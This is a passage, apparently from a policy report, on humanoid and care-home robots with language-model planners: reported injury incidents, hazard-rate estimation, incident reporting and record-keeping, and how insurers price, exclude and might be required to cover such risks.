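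Less evidence is available for Europe. The European Commission's contractor is combining national accident data with employment statistics, interviews and questionnaires to see which types of machinery are becoming more dangerous. It found the national data inconsistent and lacking in detail. At the April 2026 meeting, industry representatives and member states wanted the study to investigate whether the machine was at fault in each accident. That would be the most useful fact for estimating a hazard rate, but it is hard to establish years later from a brief entry in an insurance file. The Commission planned to present the results at the group's next meeting, tentatively set for October.

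### Humanoids in the news, 2025 and 2026

Most reports of humanoids hitting people come from news stories and videos. The OECD collects such stories in its AI Incidents Monitor and publishes AI-written summaries of them. The European Commission wants incident reporting under the AI Act to align with the monitor.

In one of the worst cases, a Unitree humanoid demonstrating martial arts at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, in August 2026 kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and she lost four teeth, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). In June, a robot that was probably a Unitree G1 kicked a boy at a show in Xinjiang that had no clear barriers. The exact cause is unknown, according to the AI Incident Database. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a dancing humanoid that hit a child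 in the face at a shopping mall in March and continued its routine.

A collision in a Chengdu mall in February is closer to what might happen in a care home. Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* reports that an elderly spectator tried to get out of a humanoid's way, bumped into it, and fell to the floor along with the robot.

In an earlier case, from 2025, a Unitree H1 lunged at a festival-goer who had held out a hand to shake. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) mentions a suspected programming or sensor error. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes another case from that year, in which a G1 kicked an engineer while copying human movements in a test.

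Near misses also reach the news if someone films them. heise online's *Malfunction* describes a video of an H1 hanging from a test frame and thrashing until engineers switched it off. Nobody was hurt, and heise could not identify the factory. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a robot pulled a student into a hug during a dance at a university in Xi'an, and staff had to drag it away. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes the hug to signal interference from drones.

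None of these eight reports identifies a language planner as the cause, and a planner probably played no part in dances, martial-arts routines and copied movements. The monitor's summary of the Shaanxi case refers to an "AI malfunction", but a robot that performs a fixed dance routine without checking for people may have done what its programmers intended. The incidents are much better evidence about the need to keep people and robots apart. In most of them, people stood within reach of a machine that could not reliably detect them, and a barrier would have prevented the injury. EU law lets companies demonstrate non-compliant machines if a sign states that they do not comply, but the companies must still take adequate measures to protect people.

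The reports also cannot be used to calculate a hazard rate, because nobody knows how many hours humanoids performed in public without hitting anyone. Eight events in 100,000 hours would be 160 times the care-home target, while eight in 100 million hours would be well within it.

### Updating the care-home estimate

A manufacturer that does know its hours can combine reported events with what it believed before. The usual method treats the earlier belief as if it were a small amount of data, *a* events in *b* hours. After *k* further events in *n* hours, the expected hazard rate is

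(*a* + *k*) ÷ (*b* + *n*).

(In statistical terms, the prior is a gamma distribution and the events follow a Poisson process.) Suppose that the care-home manufacturer's evidence before launch is worth half an event in 100,000 hours, or 5×10⁻⁶ per hour. In its first year the fleet works 2 million hours and staff report three hazardous events. The new estimate is

(0.5 + 3) ÷ (100,000 + 2,000,000) = 1.7×10⁻⁶ per hour,

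which is more than three times the target of 5×10⁻⁷. Three events are not many, so the estimate is rough: with 90% probability, the true rate lies between 5×10⁻⁷ and 3.3×10⁻⁶. The prior has little influence, since the data alone would give 1.5×10⁻⁶. Missing information matters more.

| What the manufacturer knows | Estimated hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Three events in 2 million hours | 1.7×10⁻⁶ |
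| Three more events happened, but nobody reported them | 3.1×10⁻⁶ |
| The fleet worked only 1 million hours | 3.2×10⁻⁶ |
| All three events happened during one version's 103 days in use | 5.3×10⁻⁶ for that version |
| Staff reported nothing | 2.4×10⁻⁷ |

The last row is the most worrying because a care home where staff often fail to report incidents would make the robot look safe. If staff report none of the three events, the calculation gives an 85% probability that the fleet meets its target, compared with about 5% if they report all three.

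If the manufacturer knows what share of events staff report, it can correct for underreporting by multiplying the hours by that share. At 50%, three reports in 2 million hours count as three in 1 million, and the estimate roughly doubles. The share is hard to find, but the manufacturer can estimate it by comparing two independent sources. Suppose staff report 30 dangerously hot baths in a year, the robots' temperature logs contain 40, and 20 appear in both. Staff reported half of the baths in the logs, so if they also reported half of all the others, there were 60 in total. The true number is probably higher, because both sources may miss the same baths, for instance where the sensor is broken and the resident cannot speak.

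### Near misses and the fear of lawsuits

The case for compulsory near-miss reports is that they would warn everyone before somebody dies. In a fleet with 40 hazardous events a year, dozens of reports would usually arrive before the first death, and writing them would not take much work. If every manufacturer had to file them, a company could also learn about the kettle hazard from a competitor's near miss, before one of its own customers was burned.

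Manufacturers have reason to fear near-miss reports, because a resident who is later scalded could use 40 of them as proof that the company knew of the danger. A company that expects this may define "near miss" narrowly, and a nurse may not report one if she thinks her manager will blame her. Compulsory reporting could therefore produce fewer honest reports than a voluntary system.

This fear justifies less secrecy than it seems to, because courts can already order a manufacturer to disclose its logs, whether or not it reported the incident to the regulator. But a regulator's database would make it much easier for lawyers to find patterns across hundreds of homes, so companies have reason to be concerned.

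Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator. Pilots and others report their own mistakes, NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not covered. It helps that NASA has no power to punish anyone. Compulsory reports can be protected too. EU aviation staff must report certain occurrences within 72 hours, and their employers generally may not punish them for honest mistakes.

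A nurse who forgot to check the water could report the mistake through a system like NASA's. Such a system is less suitable for a manufacturer, because removing the company's name would also remove the planner version, which other care homes need to know. Voluntary reports also cannot establish an incident rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

US road law offers a way to protect a company's reports without hiding the facts. Federal law bars the use in lawsuits of accident data that local governments compile for certain road-safety programmes. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld that protection but read it narrowly, so litigants can still get records that the police hold for their own purposes. Under a similar rule for robots, a resident scalded by a robot would be unable to use the manufacturer's near-miss report to the regulator, but she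 could still get the original logs.

A sensible rule would require manufacturers to report robot-hours, interventions and hazardous events for each planner version, but would keep descriptions of near misses confidential. Intervention counts depend partly on how cautious the driver or safety system is. California has collected counts of how often test drivers take over from self-driving cars, along with the miles driven, and a company whose drivers take over early looks worse than one whose drivers wait. A robot manufacturer could likewise lower its count by making its scanner less sensitive. Regulators should therefore use intervention counts to follow one design over time rather than to rank companies.

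### What an investigator needs

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. If a language model plans the robot's actions, the recorder has to store more than the robot's movements.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact request and the camera pictures | Whether the planner misheard the resident or misread the room |
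| The full prompt, including the developer's instructions and the robot's own notes | Whether an instruction or an old note led to the plan |
| The exact model version and sampling settings | Which other robots could produce the same plan |
| The written plan and the commands to the motors | Whether the planner or the motion controller made the mistake |
| The protective layer's readings and actions | Whether it detected the danger, and how quickly it reacted |
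| Water temperature, contact forces and staff actions | What the person was exposed to, and who stepped in |
| Hours worked on each version | The hazard rate |

All these records need a shared clock. If the scanner's clock runs two seconds ahead of the planner's, an investigator may conclude that the robot moved before it detected the resident when the reverse was true.

The investigator also needs the version of the model that the robot was using. If one "toasty" request in 100 produces scalding water, repeating the request 10,000 times with the same version, notes and pictures should give about 100 dangerous plans, enough to measure the fault rate well. Repeating it with a newer version would show little about the original fault. Suppliers can retire a model within months, so a manufacturer that rents its planner may be unable to provide the old version. Its contract should therefore require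 the supplier to keep a copy of every version used in the fleet.

Machinery law does not guarantee that authorities can obtain the model that was controlling a robot during an incident. They can request source code if they need it to check compliance, but the European Union defines source code as the currently installed software in a form that humans can understand. The billions of parameters in a language model planner do not fit that definition, and the version installed on the day of the request may not be the one that was running during the incident.

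A manufacturer with 1,000 robots can easily afford to store its records. At one megabyte per plan, the fleet's 40 million plans a year would fill 40 terabytes. Privacy is a better reason to limit the records, because the pictures may show residents undressed. The manufacturer could keep pictures only from the minutes around a stop or a complaint, but it would then have no pictures when a resident steps back from a bath that is too hot and tells nobody. Keeping the written plan and the water temperature for every bath would reveal most of those cases without a camera.

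## Expected loss: how insurers and manufacturers price the hazard

Insurers have to set a premium for a robot with a language planner before anyone has a reliable count of its hazardous events. The premium turns a hazard rate into a yearly cost, which a manufacturer can compare with the cost of making the robot safer.

### From a hazard rate to a premium

A premium starts from the expected loss, which is how often claims occur multiplied by how much they cost on average. The insurer then adds charges for its expenses, for uncertainty about the estimate, and for the chance that many claims arrive together. If a care-home robot meets the target of 5×10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, its expected loss is

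2,000 × 5×10⁻⁷ × $400,000 = $400 per robot-year.

The $400,000 is an average over all hazardous events, including near misses that cost nothing.

A manufacturer that has just started selling robots cannot show that it meets the target. Agility Robotics' humanoids have worked about 65,000 hours. Even if that many hours passed without an event, the rule of three would support only a rate below 4.6×10⁻⁵ per hour. At that rate, the expected loss would be $36,800 per robot-year, close to what a US nursing assistant earns in a year.

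An insurer that charged $36,800 would probably be overcharging, because 4.6×10⁻⁵ is an upper limit, not a best estimate. The best estimate, and so the premium, depends heavily on what the insurer assumed before the 65,000 event-free hours. If it started with the equivalent of half an event in 100,000 hours, as the care-home manufacturer did before launch, the estimate is now 3×10⁻⁶, or about $2,400 per robot-year. If it started with half an event in no hours, which amounts to knowing almost nothing, the estimate is 7.7×10⁻⁶, or about $6,150.

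Insurers fill such gaps with data from similar risks. A common method is a weighted average,

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × rate for similar risks,

where *Z* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *b*), *n* is the number of hours the robots have worked, and *b* is the number of hours that the borrowed data are worth. Suppose that claims involving warehouse robots and patient hoists suggest a rate of 2×10⁻⁶, and the insurer values this evidence at 1 million hours. In its first year the care-home fleet works 2 million hours and has one hazardous event, so its own rate is 5×10⁻⁷ and *Z* is two-thirds. The estimate is 10⁻⁶, which gives an expected loss of $800. Without the borrowed data it would be $400.

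Existing claims are more useful for estimating the cost of a robot injury than its frequency. A burn needs much the same treatment whether a carer or a robot ran the bath, but claims about hoists are little help in estimating how often a planner misunderstands an instruction like "toasty". PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* notes that insurers usually price commercial risks from past claims, equipment records and operating controls. The same robot can be riskier in one warehouse than in another, and its software may change after the insurer has written the policy. Cyber insurers have had a similar problem. According to techUK (2026), the British technology trade association, even 15 to 20 years of data on cyber incidents have limited predictive value because the threats change so quickly. Leading cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems for weaknesses instead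 of relying on old claims.

### One faulty update, thousands of claims

Suppose an insurer covers 100 care-home fleets, or 100,000 robots, all at the target rate. It expects 100 hazardous events and $40 million in claims a year. If the events are independent, even a 1-in-200 bad year would have only about 127 events and $51 million in claims. EU insurers generally have to hold enough capital to survive such a year, so this insurer needs about $11 million beyond its expected claims.

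Now suppose that half of the events come from a shared fault. Once in 50 years, an update causes 2,500 hazardous events before the manufacturer withdraws it. The long-run average is still 100 events a year, but the year of the bad update has 2,550 events and $1.02 billion in claims. The insurer needs about $980 million of extra capital. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, premiums have to cover that too.

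| Part of the premium, per robot-year | Scattered accidents | Half from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $400 | $400 |
| Charge for uncertainty | $100 | $100 |
| Return on extra capital | $9 | $784 |
| Expenses and profit (30% of the premium) | $218 | $550 |
| Premium | $727 | $1,834 |

The $100, 8% and 30% are invented, and the gap between the columns depends mainly on the 8%. At that return, the fleet whose accidents happen together costs two and a half times as much to insure, even though its hazard rate is the same. If investors wanted only 4%, the premiums would be about $721 and $1,274, a ratio of about 1.8. Covering more robots does not spread the risk if they all run the same planner. It does not reduce uncertainty about the hazard rate either, because an insurer that underestimates one planner's hazard rate underprices every robot that uses it.

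According to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by PYMNTS, a flaw in a widely used model can affect every business that runs it at once, whereas a hurricane damages one region and a fire one factory. Sonal Madhok, an analyst at the insurance broker WTW, writes that reinsurers, which insure other insurers, are studying such scenarios, although these remain speculative. Shared faults already occur in cars. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis after some drove into closed construction zones on freeways. Nobody was hurt, so the fault did not lead to mass injury claims.

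An insurer can protect itself by capping what it pays for one fault. If the bad update causes 25 events in a fleet of 1,000 robots, the loss is $10 million. With a cap of $4 million, the manufacturer must pay the other $6 million, and if it cannot, the residents do not receive that money. It would be better for everyone if the policy required the manufacturer to send each update to a few robots first, because this makes the large loss less likely instead of moving it to someone else.

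### Policies on sale in late 2026

Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux offer what they describe as the UK's first household policy for humanoid robots. *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reported the launch on 29 October. According to *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (Beinsure, 2026), the policy covers theft of or damage to the robot, sudden damage to the household's belongings, and emergency recovery after a malfunction. It also covers the owner's liability if the robot injures someone or damages a third party's property. Liability insurance normally pays for claims by other people, so an owner scalded by her own robot might get nothing from that part of the policy.

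Beinsure expects domestic robots to enter UK homes from 2027, so the insurer had to set its terms without any British claims to learn from. Beinsure also reports that manufacturers shipped more than 19,100 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026. That exceeds the 16,000 that Berg Insight forecast for the whole year, though the two figures may not cover the same machines.

In Japan, Tokio Marine & Nichido planned to start selling companies insurance for autonomously moving robots in November. The insurance would cover repairs to the robot and compensation if a malfunction harms other people, according to a Korean news report, *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장* (이, 2026).

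Chinese insurers started earlier. China Pacific Insurance (CPIC) launched a policy for commercial humanoids in October 2025, according to ReinAsia's *CPIC rolls out China’s first dedicated insurance for humanoid robot applications* (2025). Customers can pay by the day, week or month, which suits companies that lease a robot for an event, as zhangxinyue (2025) explains in *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots*. In the same article, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences criticises the pricing for taking too little account of how much the robot works, which makes premiums artificially low. In the care-home fleet, for example, an expected loss of $400 over 2,000 hours is 20 cents an hour, so a robot that works twice the hours should cost about twice as much to insure.

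Published payout limits are low compared with the cost of a serious injury. In November 2025 another Chinese insurer, PICC, issued a liability policy for delivery robots in Suzhou that pays up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000), about a third of the average loss from one hazardous event in the care-home fleet. Terms also differ between insurers. CPIC covers "abnormal operation", while PICC covers crashes caused by faulty algorithms but excludes deliberate malicious manipulation. zhangxinyue reports that policies differ on who pays when a navigation error makes an older person fall, which is one of the first claims a care home would expect.

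Axis Insurance has a programme for companies that make or use autonomous robots. PYMNTS describes it as covering injuries and property damage from failures of AI navigation or perception, as well as lost production when a software update disables a robot. A manufacturer of care-home robots would also need to check that the policy covers planning errors, such as when a robot sees the bathtub correctly but fills it with scalding water.

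### Exclusions for generative AI

US companies usually rely on general liability insurance, which pays when their business injures someone or damages property. Older policies did not mention AI, so they may cover harm caused by a robot's mistakes by default. In January 2026 Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

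PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints the wording of three insurance exclusions for generative AI. The first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. The second removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The third, which is for product liability policies and matters most to a robot manufacturer, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. The exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text and code.

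A language planner almost certainly meets that definition, because it writes plans. A vision-language-action model produces movements, but a court could regard these as responses to an instruction. A detector that only labels people in a camera image is less likely to meet the definition. Many US courts interpret "arising out of" broadly. If the planner sends a command for water at 60°C and a worn mixing valve lets it through, the insurer could argue that the scald arose out of generative AI even though a mechanical part failed.

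How widely insurers use these exclusions is still unclear. A lawyer interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but thought some would charge extra for AI risks instead, because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive. PYMNTS reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Insurers can still choose not to use an approved exclusion.

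Specialist insurers hope to sell replacement cover. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a policy from Testudo that covers bodily injury caused by relying on or interacting with AI outputs. But Testudo will not yet insure companies that customise a general model for a particular product. A care home might therefore be able to buy this cover while the manufacturer that adapted the planner could not.

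### What a manufacturer will spend on safety

Suppose that the manufacturer of the care-home fleet can choose between three levels of spending on safety.

| Safety spending per robot-year | Hazard rate per hour | Expected loss | Total cost | Cost to a manufacturer that bears half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10⁻⁶ | $800 | $800 | $400 |
| $300 | 5×10⁻⁷ | $400 | $700 | $500 |
| $1,500 | 2.5×10⁻⁷ | $200 | $1,700 | $1,600 |

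Spending $300 gives the lowest total cost. Raising spending from $300 to $1,500 prevents another 0.0005 events per robot-year, so each event prevented costs $2.4 million, six times the average loss. A manufacturer that bears every loss would choose $300, but one that bears only half would spend nothing. That would save it $100,000 a year across the fleet but lead to one more hazardous event a year. Spending $300 saves the manufacturer money only if it bears more than 75% of the loss.

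This result depends on the table's assumption of strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the courts require, as the Harvard economist Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Suppose the courts require the $300 measure. A manufacturer that bears half of any loss it is liable for still faces $400 if it spends nothing, but owes nothing beyond the $300 if it buys the measure. It therefore buys the measure, as it would if it bore any share above 37.5%. However, the court must know which measures are worth buying, and a resident burned by a robot with the sensor gets no compensation.

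A company may bear only part of the loss because it cannot pay the rest. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties whose assets are too small to cover what they owe. Faults shared across robots make this problem much worse for a robot company. Suppose a start-up owns 1,000 robots and $5 million in assets, spends nothing on safety, and has an average loss of $800,000 a year. If its accidents are scattered, it can usually pay for them. But if the whole loss comes from one bad update every 50 years, that update costs $40 million and the company can pay only $5 million. Its expected cost is therefore $100 per robot-year instead of $800. Halving the chance of the update would save the company $50 per robot-year, so it would not spend $300 per robot-year to achieve that.

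Workers' compensation has a similar effect on the care home. In the US it normally replaces an injured nurse's right to sue her employer, and it covers her medical costs and part of her wages but usually nothing for pain. Suppose the robots injure only nurses, and workers' compensation pays $100,000 of each $400,000 loss. The care home could halve the rate from 10⁻⁶ by spending $300 per robot-year on training. This would prevent $400 of harm but save the insurer only $100, which is the most the care home could get back through lower premiums. In many states the insurer can also recover its payments from a manufacturer that is at fault, which further weakens the care home's incentive to prevent injuries. The system still benefits nurses greatly because it pays them something quickly, even if nobody can explain what the planner did.

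### Can insurers set the tolerable rate?

If premiums track risk, a regulator might not need to choose a tolerable hazard rate at all. Madhok cites the researcher Anat Lior, who describes insurers as "quasi-regulatory" because they can require safety audits, human oversight and hazard testing. A stronger version of this idea needs four premises:

1. Manufacturers buy liability insurance.
2. Injured people claim for all the harm that robots cause.
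3. Insurers can tell a safer robot from a more dangerous one and charge less for it.
4. Competition keeps premiums close to the true expected loss.

Manufacturers would then buy every safety measure that costs less than the harm it prevents. In the example they would spend $300, which would bring the hazard rate to 5×10⁻⁷ even though no one had prescribed that rate.

Neither the EU's Product Liability Directive nor its Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to buy insurance. This matters less for a rich company, which has reason to avoid losses because it pays for them itself. The start-up with $5 million is most likely to go without cover, and it can lose no more than that $5 million, however much damage its robots cause.

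The premise about claims probably holds least well in a care home. A resident with dementia may be unable to say who ran the bath, and her family may never hear about a minor burn. Retired people have no lost wages to claim, so their deaths can cost an insurer less than the death of a nurse. If claims cover only half of the harm, the manufacturer spends nothing, as in the last column of the table. Wang similarly points out that most Chinese policies cover only physical injury and leave out emotional harm and leaks of private data.

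Telling safe robots from dangerous ones by their claims is also difficult. Suppose one fleet has the $300 sensor and averages one event a year, while an otherwise identical fleet without it averages two. Distinguishing them at two standard deviations would take about 12 years of claims. An insurer with 12 fleets of each kind could do it in a year if the fleets do not share faults and the planner stays the same, which gives it an advantage over any single manufacturer.

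Before any claims come in, an insurer can still check that the robots have sensors, that baths have mixing valves and that the manufacturer releases updates in stages, and give a discount for each. The planner is much harder to inspect. techUK reports a warning that AI insurance may not encourage safety as promised unless it is priced accurately, and that underwriting based on broad trends in lawsuits is unlikely to do so. Testudo promises customers a policy without time-consuming audits. That makes the policy easier to sell, but an insurer that doesn't look at a customer's safeguards can hardly give discounts for them.

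Competition can also push premiums below the expected loss. Suppose the true expected loss is $800, five insurers each estimate it with a typical error of 30%, and the manufacturer takes the cheapest offer. The lowest of the five estimates will be about $520 on average. If that insurer halves its estimate for a robot with the sensor, the discount is $260, so the manufacturer will not pay $300 for the sensor even though it prevents $400 of harm. Experienced insurers add a margin to correct for this. New entrants to a small market may not, and it can take years for enough claims to arrive to show that their premiums are too low.

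Premiums can be too high as well. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports an underwriter's warning that fewer robotaxi injuries may not reduce liability losses in US courts, where juries sometimes award enormous sums. A premium is therefore a poor measure of the hazard rate. An expected loss of $400 could come from a robot with 5×10⁻⁷ events per hour at $400,000 each, or from one with a fifth of that hazard rate, 10⁻⁷ per hour, at $2 million each.

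Even a perfectly priced premium does not limit how many people a robot injures. A manufacturer whose robots earn enough can pay $36,800 a year for each one and keep injuring people, unless the insurer refuses to cover it. The average loss also doesn't show who gets hurt, so an insurer would have no objection to a robot that moved most of the risk onto residents with dementia. Insurers are well placed to make manufacturers fit known safeguards, but saying they can choose the tolerable rate overstates what they can do.

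### The case for compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would make the first premise hold and largely solve the problem of firms too poor to pay. If the start-up had to insure the full $40 million, the insurer would compensate its residents after a bad update. An insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge at least $800 per robot-year for expected losses, compared with the $100 the company bears without insurance. If a $300 safety measure halved the risk, the premium would fall by $400, so the company would buy it.

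Britain's 2018 law on automated vehicles offers a precedent. The insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Under the same arrangement for robots, a burned resident would not have to wait for compensation while the robot manufacturer and the model developer argued over who caused the scald.

The main objection is that insurance can make a manufacturer less careful. Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how much care a company takes, and to weaken them when insurers cannot. An earlier version of the paper, Shavell (2004), concludes that requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets may be better in the second case. For robots, the effect probably differs between parts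 of the machine, because an insurer can see whether a bath has a valve but cannot easily see how well the manufacturer tested the planner.

Insurers usually deal with carelessness they cannot see by making the customer pay part of each claim. If the premium did not depend on safety, the care-home manufacturer would have to pay more than 75% of every loss before the $300 measure was worth buying. The start-up could not pay 75% of $40 million, which is why it needed insurance.

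Compulsory cover could also keep good companies out of the market. A new manufacturer with 65,000 event-free hours might face an expected-loss charge of $2,400 or $6,150 per robot-year, while a rival with a long record pays $400. If the newcomer's robots are just as safe, residents lose a useful product because of missing data. Defenders of compulsory cover can answer that nobody yet knows whether the robots are as safe, and that residents should not bear that risk without compensation. That seems right for bathing and lifting, but a robot that only delivers trays could reasonably start with much less cover.

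Economists disagree about how strict the entry rule should be. Shavell (2002) argues that asset requirements are desirable only when the victims are not the company's customers, presumably because customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. Care-home residents do not fit neatly into either group, because the home buys the robot and the residents live with it. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, by Kim and Koh, shows that a complete ban on those who cannot pay may be best when care affects the size of the harm instead of its likelihood. Releasing updates in stages is partly that kind of care, because it limits how many people one fault can injure.

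A legal minimum would have to grow with the fleet. Cover of 1 million yuan would be far too little for a fault in 1,000 robots, while $10 million would pay for 25 average events. Insurers might also refuse to sell the required cover, as the new exclusions suggest some would, and could then keep robots off the market. Compulsory cover may also influence courts. Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, describes how compulsory motor insurance influenced courts across the common law world to raise the standard of care for drivers. A similar shift for robots would help injured residents but make past claims an even worse guide to future premiums.

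If private insurers will not take the risk, manufacturers could pay into a common fund. Buchanan, in a presentation on insurance for AI and robots, lists a similar US proposal for cars, modelled on the national programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. For the care-home fleet at its target rate, a levy of 20 cents per robot-hour would cover the expected loss before expenses. A flat levy would give manufacturers no reason to buy sensors, so the fund would have to charge less for robots with proven safeguards. It would also need reserves, because a single bad update could cause losses equal to 25 years of the fleet's contributions.
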